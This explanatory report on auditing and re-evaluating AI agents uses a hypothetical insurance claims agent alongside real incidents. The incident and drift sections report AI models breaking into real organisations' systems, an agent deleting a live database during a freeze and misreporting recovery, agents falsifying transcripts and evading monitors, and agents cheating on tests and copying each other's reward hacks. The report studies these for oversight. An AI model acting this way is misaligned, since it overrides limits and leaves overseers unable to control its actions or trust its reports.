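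To apply this, the insurer needs to know which approvals were right. A second adjuster could decide a random sample of 100 approved claims again without seeing the first decision. If the first adjuster had caught every mistake, the sample would contain no mistakes. If the first adjuster had missed 45, the sample would contain about three on average, and the chance of finding none would be under 5%. Repeating this each month would establish the baseline that Ray and colleagues ask for.

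*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends auditing a sample of the cases where people agree with the machine, requiring a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and making people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. According to research cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), committing first reduces overreliance, but people prefer and trust designs that don't require it. An adjuster under time pressure may well type in any figure to get to the agent's proposal.

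Approval rates are even less informative when people can intervene at other times. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. Someone who looked only at approvals would conclude that these users had stopped paying attention.

### California stops counting disengagements

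California recently dropped a measure of this kind. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, or times when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The last figures, in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), cover more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025. The department warned that they were not designed for comparing companies.

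Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, still drew conclusions from the disengagement figures. It pointed to a "sharp decline" at Nuro, which plans to provide robotaxis with Uber. Nuro's cars went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its software may have become worse, or Nuro may have tested on harder roads or told its drivers to take over sooner. The ratio can't show which of these happened. It also improves when a driver fails to intervene when necessary.

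California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must instead report takeovers caused by a system failure, cars that get stuck, and hard braking. Commenters had asked for the change partly to avoid burdensome reporting.

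The new measures differ in how much they depend on human judgement. Somebody still has to decide whether a driver took over because of a failure. Hard braking is easier to establish because a sensor can measure it whether or not the driver reacted. The February proposal defined it as losing at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The nearest equivalents for the insurer are returned payments and complaints that turn out to be justified. These don't depend on the adjuster's attention, but they arrive late and miss customers who never complain.

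### Does the log just blame whoever clicked?

The e-bike entry records Adjuster 7 and the minute of the approval, but not the manager who decided that adjusters would see a four-line summary, or whoever set the number of claims they must handle in a day. Critics can fairly object that such a log gives the company someone to blame, usually a junior employee.

Research on oversight partly supports this objection. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with the monitoring work they do worst, and Ben Green's argument that human oversight of government algorithms is a rubber stamp in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that supervising a machine erodes the skills that supervision requires. After a year of approving valuations, for example, an adjuster may no longer be able to value a bike. The Singapore Consensus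 also mentions work at Google DeepMind on attacks designed to tire out reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries, which could lead an adjuster to approve a payment as the attacker planned.

The best reply is to record more about the conditions of the decision. Besides the copy of what Adjuster 7 saw, the trail could include how many claims the adjuster decided that hour, how long each was open, and who approved the summary's design and the daily quota. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a clinic where an AI system drafts doctors' notes and patients then miss follow-up care. They want investigators to see how often doctors accepted drafts with minimal edits, and what approvals and risk assessments accompanied the wider rollout. If nearly every doctor accepted nearly every draft, blaming the one doctor whose patient was harmed would overlook a problem across the clinic.

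*Auditable Claims* also separates whether a violation occurred from who is to blame. The finding that email 23 had no grant establishes a violation of P-7, but not what the user intended or who is legally responsible.

This reply works only if the insurer records its own decisions as carefully as its employees' clicks, and it has an obvious reason not to. The insurer chooses which fields to record, and a trail that included every approval but no quotas would pass all the integrity checks. Adjusters, or a regulator on their behalf, would need a say in choosing the fields before the agent goes live, and access to the entries about their own decisions when somebody questions those decisions.

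## What have stored records shown in real incidents?

In July 2026, Anthropic found from its own stored transcripts that its Claude models had broken into the computer systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The earliest break-in had been on record for about three months, but the company hadn't looked for evidence of one.

### How Anthropic found the break-ins

In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, and in a few runs the models attacked real organisations.

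On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company did not begin searching its own transcripts until two days after this disclosure. By the next day it had found three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after scoring the tests, the break-ins might have gone undetected.

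According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for measuring common errors but often misses rare ones. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six that involved a break-in, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. The reviewer would then have had to spot the break-in among 10 to 34 hours of recorded work.

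The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents to search, and they missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August because they had to gather transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and was going to investigate. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. An insurer searching for every claim decided by a faulty version could guard against the same mistake by first listing everywhere it keeps records, including test systems and contractors' machines. It could then compare the number of runs in each place with the number searched.

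Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the scan as what it took to find the four, but Anthropic knew about all of them before it began. The article is more persuasive when it argues that reporting duties start when a company knows about an incident, and that few other developers could afford a search this large.

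Finding the four incidents again is weak evidence that the scan works. A scan that catches half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches 80% would do so about 41% of the time. The scan also looked for only one kind of trouble. A model that did damage without going online would probably not have reached the second stage.

Because Anthropic had kept the full transcripts and not only a summary, it could also correct its own explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. In September, after a closer reading and some reruns, Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly. It conceded that it should not have made such strong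 claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements.

### Replit and the agent's own account

Anthropic's investigators could read a record of everything the models had done. By contrast, much of the public account of the best-known accident with a programming agent comes from the agent itself.

In July 2025, the AI agent of the programming platform Replit deleted an app's live database despite an order to freeze changes. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had given the order while building the app with the agent. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it rated the damage at 95 out of 100 and said it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reports. Like a model's written reasoning, such an answer can give an investigator a lead but doesn't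 prove the cause.

Lemkin was able to check one of the agent's statements, that nothing could restore the database, and it was wrong. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he reported that the platform's rollback function had worked, whereas Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data manually. Replit's documentation would have been a better source than the agent. The Stack quotes a passage from it that describes a rollback covering database changes.

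The mistake also appears in the OECD's incident monitor, a reference source. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had reported getting the data back. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. Counts of permanent losses based on such entries will be too high.

The best-supported explanation for the deletion is that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and live operation at the time, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so an agent working on the app could reach real data. That explains how the deletion was possible, but not why the agent attempted it during a freeze. To find that out, an investigator would need the exact command, the time it was issued and the instructions in the model's context. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem,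 NDTV reported, but the company does not seem to have published one.

According to the passage quoted by The Stack, a rollback discarded the conversation with the agent as well as the changes to the database. A user who restored the lost data could therefore also erase part of the record of how the agent had lost it. The insurer should keep its audit trail outside any system that a restore resets.

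### What Cruise showed regulators and what it told them

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had video of its worst accident. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Fortune (2024) reports that in early communication with some regulators, Cruise said the car had stopped after hitting her but did not mention that it had then dragged her.

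Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out how this had happened. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports the firm's finding that Cruise staff played the video for officials, or tried to, in several meetings. Transmission problems made it hard or impossible for some officials to see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. The staff could therefore believe they had disclosed the dragging even though the officials left without knowing about it.

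The law firm did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead anyone. It blamed technical difficulties, bad decisions and misplaced priorities, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). There were early reasons to be cautious about this finding. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. He also noted that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024, the US Department of Justice announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with an account based mainly on bad connections and poor judgement.

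A copy of the video would have served the officials better than a showing, because they could have replayed it, passed it to an engineer and compared it with Cruise's written account. But a copy alone may not be enough when the record is long. If the insurer answered the e-bike customer's complaint with all 20 log entries for the claim, the customer could easily miss the one that names the 2023 contract terms. The insurer should send the entries and also state plainly that the agent used the wrong edition.

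### Horizon and the audit data that few people requested

The British Post Office's Horizon system contained no AI, but its history shows what can happen when an organisation trusts a computer's records without checking them. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, which kept the accounts of post office branches from around 2000. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, to make up the money. The Post Office prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. The public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams reported in the first volume of its report (2025) that about 1,000 people had been convicted in cases that relied on Horizon.

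In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), a civil case brought by more than 500 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in Horizon could create shortfalls that did not exist. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete a branch's transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. In the older version of Horizon, staff could insert a transaction that seemed to come from the branch's own counter, so anyone reading the accounts later would attribute it to the subpostmaster. Similarly, if an engineer at the insurer could correct a payment under Adjuster 7's name, anyone reading the record would attribute the correction to the adjuster.

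Fujitsu also kept a much fuller archive of what had happened at each branch. The Post Office could request extracts from this audit data, though its contract included only a set number of requests a year, and subpostmasters could not retrieve the data themselves. The technical experts in the Bates case agreed that the Post Office's practice was to rule on disputed shortfalls without consulting the full audit data. It relied on more limited reports. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because of failures of investigation and disclosure. For many of the defendants, the court found no sign that anyone had obtained the audit data for the original case.

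Cost may be part of the explanation, but the Post Office's confidence in Horizon probably mattered more. The inquiry concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the older version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that the data were always accurate. English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. To challenge that presumption, a subpostmaster needed the data that the prosecution had not requested.

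The archive might have exposed a duplicated transaction, but it would not have cleared everyone, because a remote insertion that looked like the branch's own work could look the same in the archive. Still, the insurer should adopt a rule that the Post Office lacked, requiring someone to retrieve the complete trail for the disputed claims and give the accused person a copy before the insurer accuses a customer or an adjuster of fraud.

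### When there is too much to read

A person could have read the audit data for one branch, but the records of AI agents can be far too long for that. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would have taken one person more than thirty years to read full time.

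The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent missed a large part of the data while preparing a figure, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that an investigation like this would not have been possible in six days without AI.

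The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had slanted its reports. Some agents had also falsified entries in their own transcripts, and the automated search for such entries missed several.

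Anthropic measured a similar weakness in one of its own monitors, which uses a Claude model to read transcripts after the event and flag dangerous behaviour. Anthropic tested it on the most serious of the four incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

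Hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. An organisation could run the monitor on each transcript with and without the reasoning and follow up if either version is flagged, but this would roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms.

Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

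The insurer's log is small by comparison, but 10,000 claims a month is still too many for people to read, so the insurer might also search in stages. A simple program could pick out claims with warning signs, such as contract terms from the wrong year or two payments just below €1,000 to the same account. If it picked 400, a model could read those and pass the 40 most suspicious to a person. Each stage misses some of the wrong decisions. If the program catches 90% of them and the model recognises 80% of the ones it receives, 28% never reach a person.

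Losses at the first stage are the hardest to notice because nobody looks at those claims again. The insurer could have a person check a random 300 of the 9,600 claims that the program cleared. If all 300 were correct, the error rate among the cleared claims would very probably be below 1%, which could still mean almost 100 wrong decisions a month. To test the model, the insurer could mix in old claims with known errors and count how many the model finds. With a few dozen of these, the insurer would learn more about the search than Anthropic could from four.

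Neither check helps if some records were left out of the search, as with Anthropic's missing batch. METR tested for missing records by picking 100 of the attacking agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The insurer could do the same with 100 random payments from its bank statement.

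## Why does one evaluation not stay valid?

Before launch, the insurer's agent got 5 of 500 past claims wrong, and management approved it on the basis of that 1%. The figure describes one version of the agent, with particular instructions, tools and limits, working through 500 particular claims one at a time. It also depends on which answers the insurer considered correct at the time. Management wanted to know how many of next month's claims the agent would get wrong. The test answers that only if next month resembles the test in everything that affects the agent's decisions, and a lot can change in a few months:

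| What the 1% depends on | During the test | A few months later |
|---|---|---|
| The claims | Hardly any e-bike batteries | One claim in ten is for a battery |
| The correct answers | Market value for a stolen bike | Price of a new bike |
| The agent | The model that the provider used then | A different model |
| The people | Customers who expected a human to decide | Customers who know about the €1,000 limit |
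| The setting | One claim at a time | Several agents that read each other's notes |

### New claims and new answers

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (2021), an article on AI in radiology, distinguishes three kinds of change in the data:

- *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, such as a growing share of battery claims.
- *Prior probability shift* is a change in how common each correct answer is. If fraud doubles, an agent that misses one fraudulent claim in ten will miss twice as many.
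- *Concept drift* is a change in the relationship between the input and the correct answer. Under the insurer's 2025 terms, the same stolen bike is worth a larger payment than under the 2023 terms.

Covariate shift can raise the error rate of an agent that hasn't changed. Suppose the agent gets 0.9% of ordinary claims wrong but 20% of battery claims. When one claim in 200 is for a battery, the overall error rate is 1%. If the share rises to one in ten, it becomes 2.8%, or about 280 wrong decisions a month. A test of 500 claims before the shift would have included only two or three battery claims, too few to reveal the weakness.

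Concept drift can also mislead anyone who repeats the test. If the agent keeps paying market value after the terms change, a rerun of the 500 old claims will still score those payments as correct, because the stored answers are based on the old terms.

### What happened to hospital systems

Much of the evidence on systems in use comes from hospitals, which usually find out eventually whether a patient fell ill. In one well-known case, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software in the US, offered a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 study that tested the model on close to 40,000 hospital stays. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above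 a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. They found 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model had partly learned to predict what clinicians had already noticed. The case shows how much a model's score depends on how the outcome is defined. It is weaker evidence that patients differ from one hospital to another.

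*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of that. It tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which can be tuned to each hospital's own data, on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC was between 82% and 92%. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system would have had to set its alarm at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed more cases than expected.

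Those comparisons are between places. To study the effect of time, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four standard types of model on 32 data sets from hospitals, airlines, finance and weather records. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 launches on random dates. Each time, they trained the model on one year of data and measured its error again dT days after the launch date t<sub>0</sub>:

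E<sub>rel</sub>(dT) = MSE(t<sub>0</sub> + dT) / MSE(t<sub>0</sub>)

MSE is the mean squared error, so a ratio of 2 means it has doubled since training. Performance declined over time in 91% of the combinations, even though the researchers had chosen data without sudden jumps. The decline was sometimes abrupt. On one data set, a neural network predicted accurately for a year and then began to fail, while a simpler model stayed accurate throughout. These were all small models that predict a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, so the 91% figure can't be applied to an insurance agent.

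*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems that one large healthcare organisation used for 18 to 24 months without changing them. System A predicted which patients would deteriorate, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D estimated risk from scans. Besides the AUC, Kopanitsa measured calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. If a system is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

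| System | AUC before launch | AUC, first six months | AUC afterwards | Slope before launch | Slope, first six months | Slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 81% | 78% | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 80% | 79% | 75% | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 84% | 83% | 82% | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 86% | 83% | 79% | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, Systems A and B still ranked patients almost as well as before, but their risk estimates had already become less reliable. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed this late, and staff who act when the risk passes a fixed threshold would have relied on misleading numbers. The insurer could have the same problem if its agent refers claims above a certain fraud score to the adjuster. The agent might still score suspicious claims higher than harmless ones even though the threshold no longer separates them well.

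The decline in calibration correlated much more strongly with missing and late data than with changes in the patients' age or other demographics. In Systems A and B, the increasingly missing data included recent vital signs and laboratory results that hadn't arrived yet. This correlation comes from a single organisation, but it suggests that missing data is worth monitoring, which takes little effort. If the insurer's new app lets customers send photos a day after the claim form, the agent may start deciding claims without photos, even though the customers and the damage haven't changed. The insurer can count missing photos the same day, whereas complaints about wrong decisions take longer to arrive. The organisation in the study similarly waited two to eight weeks for confirmed diagnoses in System C.

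Kopanitsa's systems are one example. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) mentions another, a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false alarms increased over time.

### A different model, prompt or tool

The insurer's agent may change far more than the hospital systems did, because the provider can replace the model inside it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

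Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows large differences between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Faisal gives 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. A provider that switched to a cheaper model from the same family could therefore make the insurer's agent much less trustworthy, and an upgrade could improve it, but the insurer could no longer rely on its old test after either change.

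These figures compare separate models, so they don't show how a product changes after a silent update. They are also imprecise because they come from only 25 scenarios. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly due to chance. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 8.0% and 62.8%.

A model's behavior also depends on its instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% by changing only the prompt. However, the strictest prompt increased cheating in four of the models.

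A tool can change without anybody touching the agent. If the outside service that values bikes starts quoting prices without sales tax, the agent will underpay every customer whose claim depends on a valuation, but no version number in the insurer's own log will change. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends that laboratories assess the effect of every new scanner, staining method or software version, and revalidate the AI where the change warrants it.

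Even a higher payment limit matters, because although the agent makes as many mistakes as before, more of them result in payments that no adjuster has seen.

### People who adapt, and data that the agent has shaped

The 500 test claims date from when adjusters decided every claim. Once the agent is running, customers may notice that the insurer pays claims of €990 within minutes but takes days over claims of €1,010. Some will round down, and others will split one loss into two claims. A fraudster will probably try €990 first. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists such adaptation among the reasons why tests before release are not enough. One of its examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that users quickly taught to post abuse.

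Staff adapt as well. *From model failure to system harm* reports that doctors performing colonoscopies respond less to the software's prompts as they work through a series of procedures. If the insurer tests the agent with a fresh, curious adjuster, it will overestimate how many errors the two will catch in their sixth month together.

An AI system can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. When a hospital system warns that a patient is deteriorating and doctors treat the patient in time to avoid intensive care, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. This could explain some of the decline that Kopanitsa measured. The analysis accounted for missing data, delays, the mix of patients and, for two of the systems, whether staff dismissed alerts, but not for treatment that a prediction had prompted.

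The insurer could run into a similar problem when it updates its test. The obvious source of new cases is last quarter's closed claims, but the agent decided most of those. If the insurer takes those decisions as the correct answers, it will be checking whether the agent agrees with itself. Every underpayment would count as correct, except the few that customers complained about, and the score could approach 100% while the errors continued.

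*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the same difficulty in radiology. Once software reports normal X-rays on its own, hospitals lose their usual audits of discrepancies in radiologists' reports. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal. Incident reports probably could not replace this, according to the article, because few people file them. The insurer's blind rechecks of approved claims should also include small claims that the agent paid on its own.

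Researchers seem to have described these feedback effects more often than they have measured them, so it's hard to say how quickly the effects would invalidate the insurer's 1% figure.

### Agents that behave differently in company

An evaluation can also be misleading from the first day if it leaves out something about the environment where the agent will work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, demonstrated this with programming agents. Each agent had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected, which its instructions forbade.

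When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which listed each teammate's code and marked it as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The models and the rule against cheating were the same for lone agents and teams, so an evaluator who had tested only lone agents would have greatly underestimated cheating among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

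Adding one sentence to the instructions also increased cheating. When Vaid told some lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had neither that sentence nor earlier work to look at. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the file still cheated. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, but they may also have learned from the file how to pass a test they had been unable to pass. The results offer some support for both explanations.

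Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, whereas the rate for GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 17% with no accepted cheat in view to 58% with one. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that resists in one setting may not in another.

The habit of cheating didn't always last. In one experiment, a fresh agent took over a new problem with only its predecessor's notes. It cheated in 39% of cases if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and in 32% if the predecessor hadn't. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test.

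The insurer tested its agent on one claim at a time. In service, several copies of the agent might write notes in shared files. One copy might split a payment in two to stay under the limit, and note that the payment system accepted both halves. If claims agents behave like the programming agents, other copies that read the note may do the same. The insurer could check for this by adding files with such a note to its test.

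Some effects of using a system in a particular setting build up too slowly to appear in any single test case. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, give the example of a school chatbot on which teachers and pupils gradually come to rely too much, even though each answer may be fine on its own. They argue that ordinary benchmarks filter out differences in how people use a system, which are exactly what an organisation needs to know about. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them, which makes the gap between test and use harder to measure.

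### Rare failures and inconsistent answers

Even if nothing changes, a test of 500 claims is likely to miss rare failures. Suppose the agent gets stuck in a loop on one claim in 5,000 and pays the same customer forty times. This would happen about twice a month, but the test would have a 90% chance of missing it.

Because a model's answers can vary between runs, running each test case once also doesn't show what kind of error the agent makes. The insurer's 5 errors in 500 might come from five difficult claims that the agent always gets wrong, or the agent might have a 1% chance of getting any claim wrong, however simple. Both would produce about the same score, but they need different remedies. In the first case, the insurer can work out what the five claims have in common and send similar ones to the adjuster. In the second, two customers with identical claims may get different decisions,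 and no rule based on the claims could predict which decision will be wrong.

Running the test again would distinguish the two cases, because the same five claims would fail in the first and probably a different handful in the second. Gray Swan averages its results over repeated runs for a similar reason. According to Faisal, it runs each variant of a scenario five times. The total score also varies by chance between runs, so a rise from 1% to 1.4% doesn't prove that the agent has become worse.

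### The case against testing again

Some systems hardly change. The insurer could run a fixed model on its own servers, freeze the prompt and use the agent only for a product whose claims look the same every year. Vela and colleagues found some models whose errors stayed almost level for several years. In Kopanitsa's study, the AUC of System C fell by two percentage points, which was within the margin of error. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes decline over time as a potential risk, not an inevitable one, and warns against reading the 91% from Vela and colleagues as the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

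That is a fair correction, but freezing a system prevents only the changes that the insurer or the provider would make to it. All four hospital systems were frozen, and the calibration slope still fell in every one. The insurer also can't safely wait until its claims look different before testing again. Vela and colleagues found some models that performed well on drifting data and others that failed on steady data, so steady claims are reassuring but don't prove that the agent still works. If the agent is frozen and its claims are steady, the insurer has good reason to test less often, but not to stop testing.

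Cost is a stronger objection. Rerunning the 500 old claims costs little more than the model fees, but new claims need correct answers that only people can supply. At ten minutes each, 500 claims take 83 hours, about half of one adjuster's month. Schwartz and colleagues concede that the broader evaluation they recommend, with many participants in realistic settings, may be beyond the means of individual teams, and they call for shared methods and tools.

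Whether the work is worth it depends on what errors cost. If an adjuster's time costs €50 an hour, the 83 hours come to about €4,200. If a wrong decision costs the insurer €100 on average, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% costs €20,000 a month, so a test that uncovers the rise a month earlier saves several times what it costs. For an agent that only sorts incoming post, the test could easily cost more than it saves.

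Reusing a test also makes it less informative. If developers adjust the prompt after every failure until the agent passes on all 500 claims, they have fitted it to those claims, and the score no longer predicts much about others. The claims may also leak into training. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this. The insurer can't keep its claims completely private if the model runs on the provider's servers, because every test sends them there, so it would need a contract that forbids the provider from training on them. Vadlamani and colleagues recall that companies have engineered products to do well on known tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

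A score that rises every month may therefore mean that the agent is improving or that the test is becoming less reliable. The insurer can check by adding claims from the past few weeks that a person has decided independently. The provider can't have trained the model on claims that didn't exist yet. If the agent does much worse on them than on the old 500, either the old score was too high or the claims have changed.

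## How often should a system be re-evaluated, and how is a real change told from chance?

Because fresh test claims need correct answers from people, the insurer has to choose how often to test and what should prompt an extra test. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a framework for deciding whether an AI system in service may keep running, and divides the continuing work into four activities:

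| Activity | When | What it can establish | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When an approval or a piece of evidence expires | Whether the evidence is still current | Management checks the date and version of every test behind the approval |
| Continuous monitoring | Daily to monthly, mostly automatic | Whether a signal has crossed a preset threshold | A program counts missing photos and payments just under €1,000 |
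| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and monitors work when something fails | A tester tries to get €1,200 paid without an adjuster |
| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, an incident, a crossed threshold or an extension of the system's powers | Whether specific evidence still holds | The insurer tests a new model version |

Nobody has tested whether R-BED improves decisions, and Srivastava calls its intervals illustrative. The division is still useful because one activity can't replace another. For example, counting missing photos every day doesn't test whether the €1,000 limit would stop a larger payment.

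The intervals depend mainly on how much harm a failure could do. For the most dangerous systems, Srivastava suggests daily automatic checks, weekly human review, monthly tests of the safeguards and an approval that expires after 90 days. A wrong insurance payment does moderate harm, but exposure is high at 10,000 claims a month. Under these rules, the insurer's agent would probably need daily automatic checks, monthly human review, quarterly tests of the safeguards and a new approval every 180 days. Once the insurer had good evidence that the safeguards work, it could move to weekly checks, quarterly human review, safeguard tests every six months and a new approval every year.

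### Triggers for the insurance agent

A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires a new test. Without one, a manager who wants an update in service by Friday can decide that it is too small to matter. The insurer's list might look like this, with numbers that it would have to adjust to its own business:

| Trigger | What the insurer tests |
|---|---|
| The provider announces a new model version | The 500 old claims and 300 recent ones, before the version decides real claims |
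| An automatic check suggests an unannounced change | The same claims, within two days |
| New contract terms take effect | 100 claims under the new terms, with new correct answers |
| Batteries exceed 2% of a month's claims | 100 random battery claims |
| The valuation service's average quote moves by 10% | 50 quotes against shop prices |
| A manager wants to raise the €1,000 limit | 300 random claims between the old limit and the new one |
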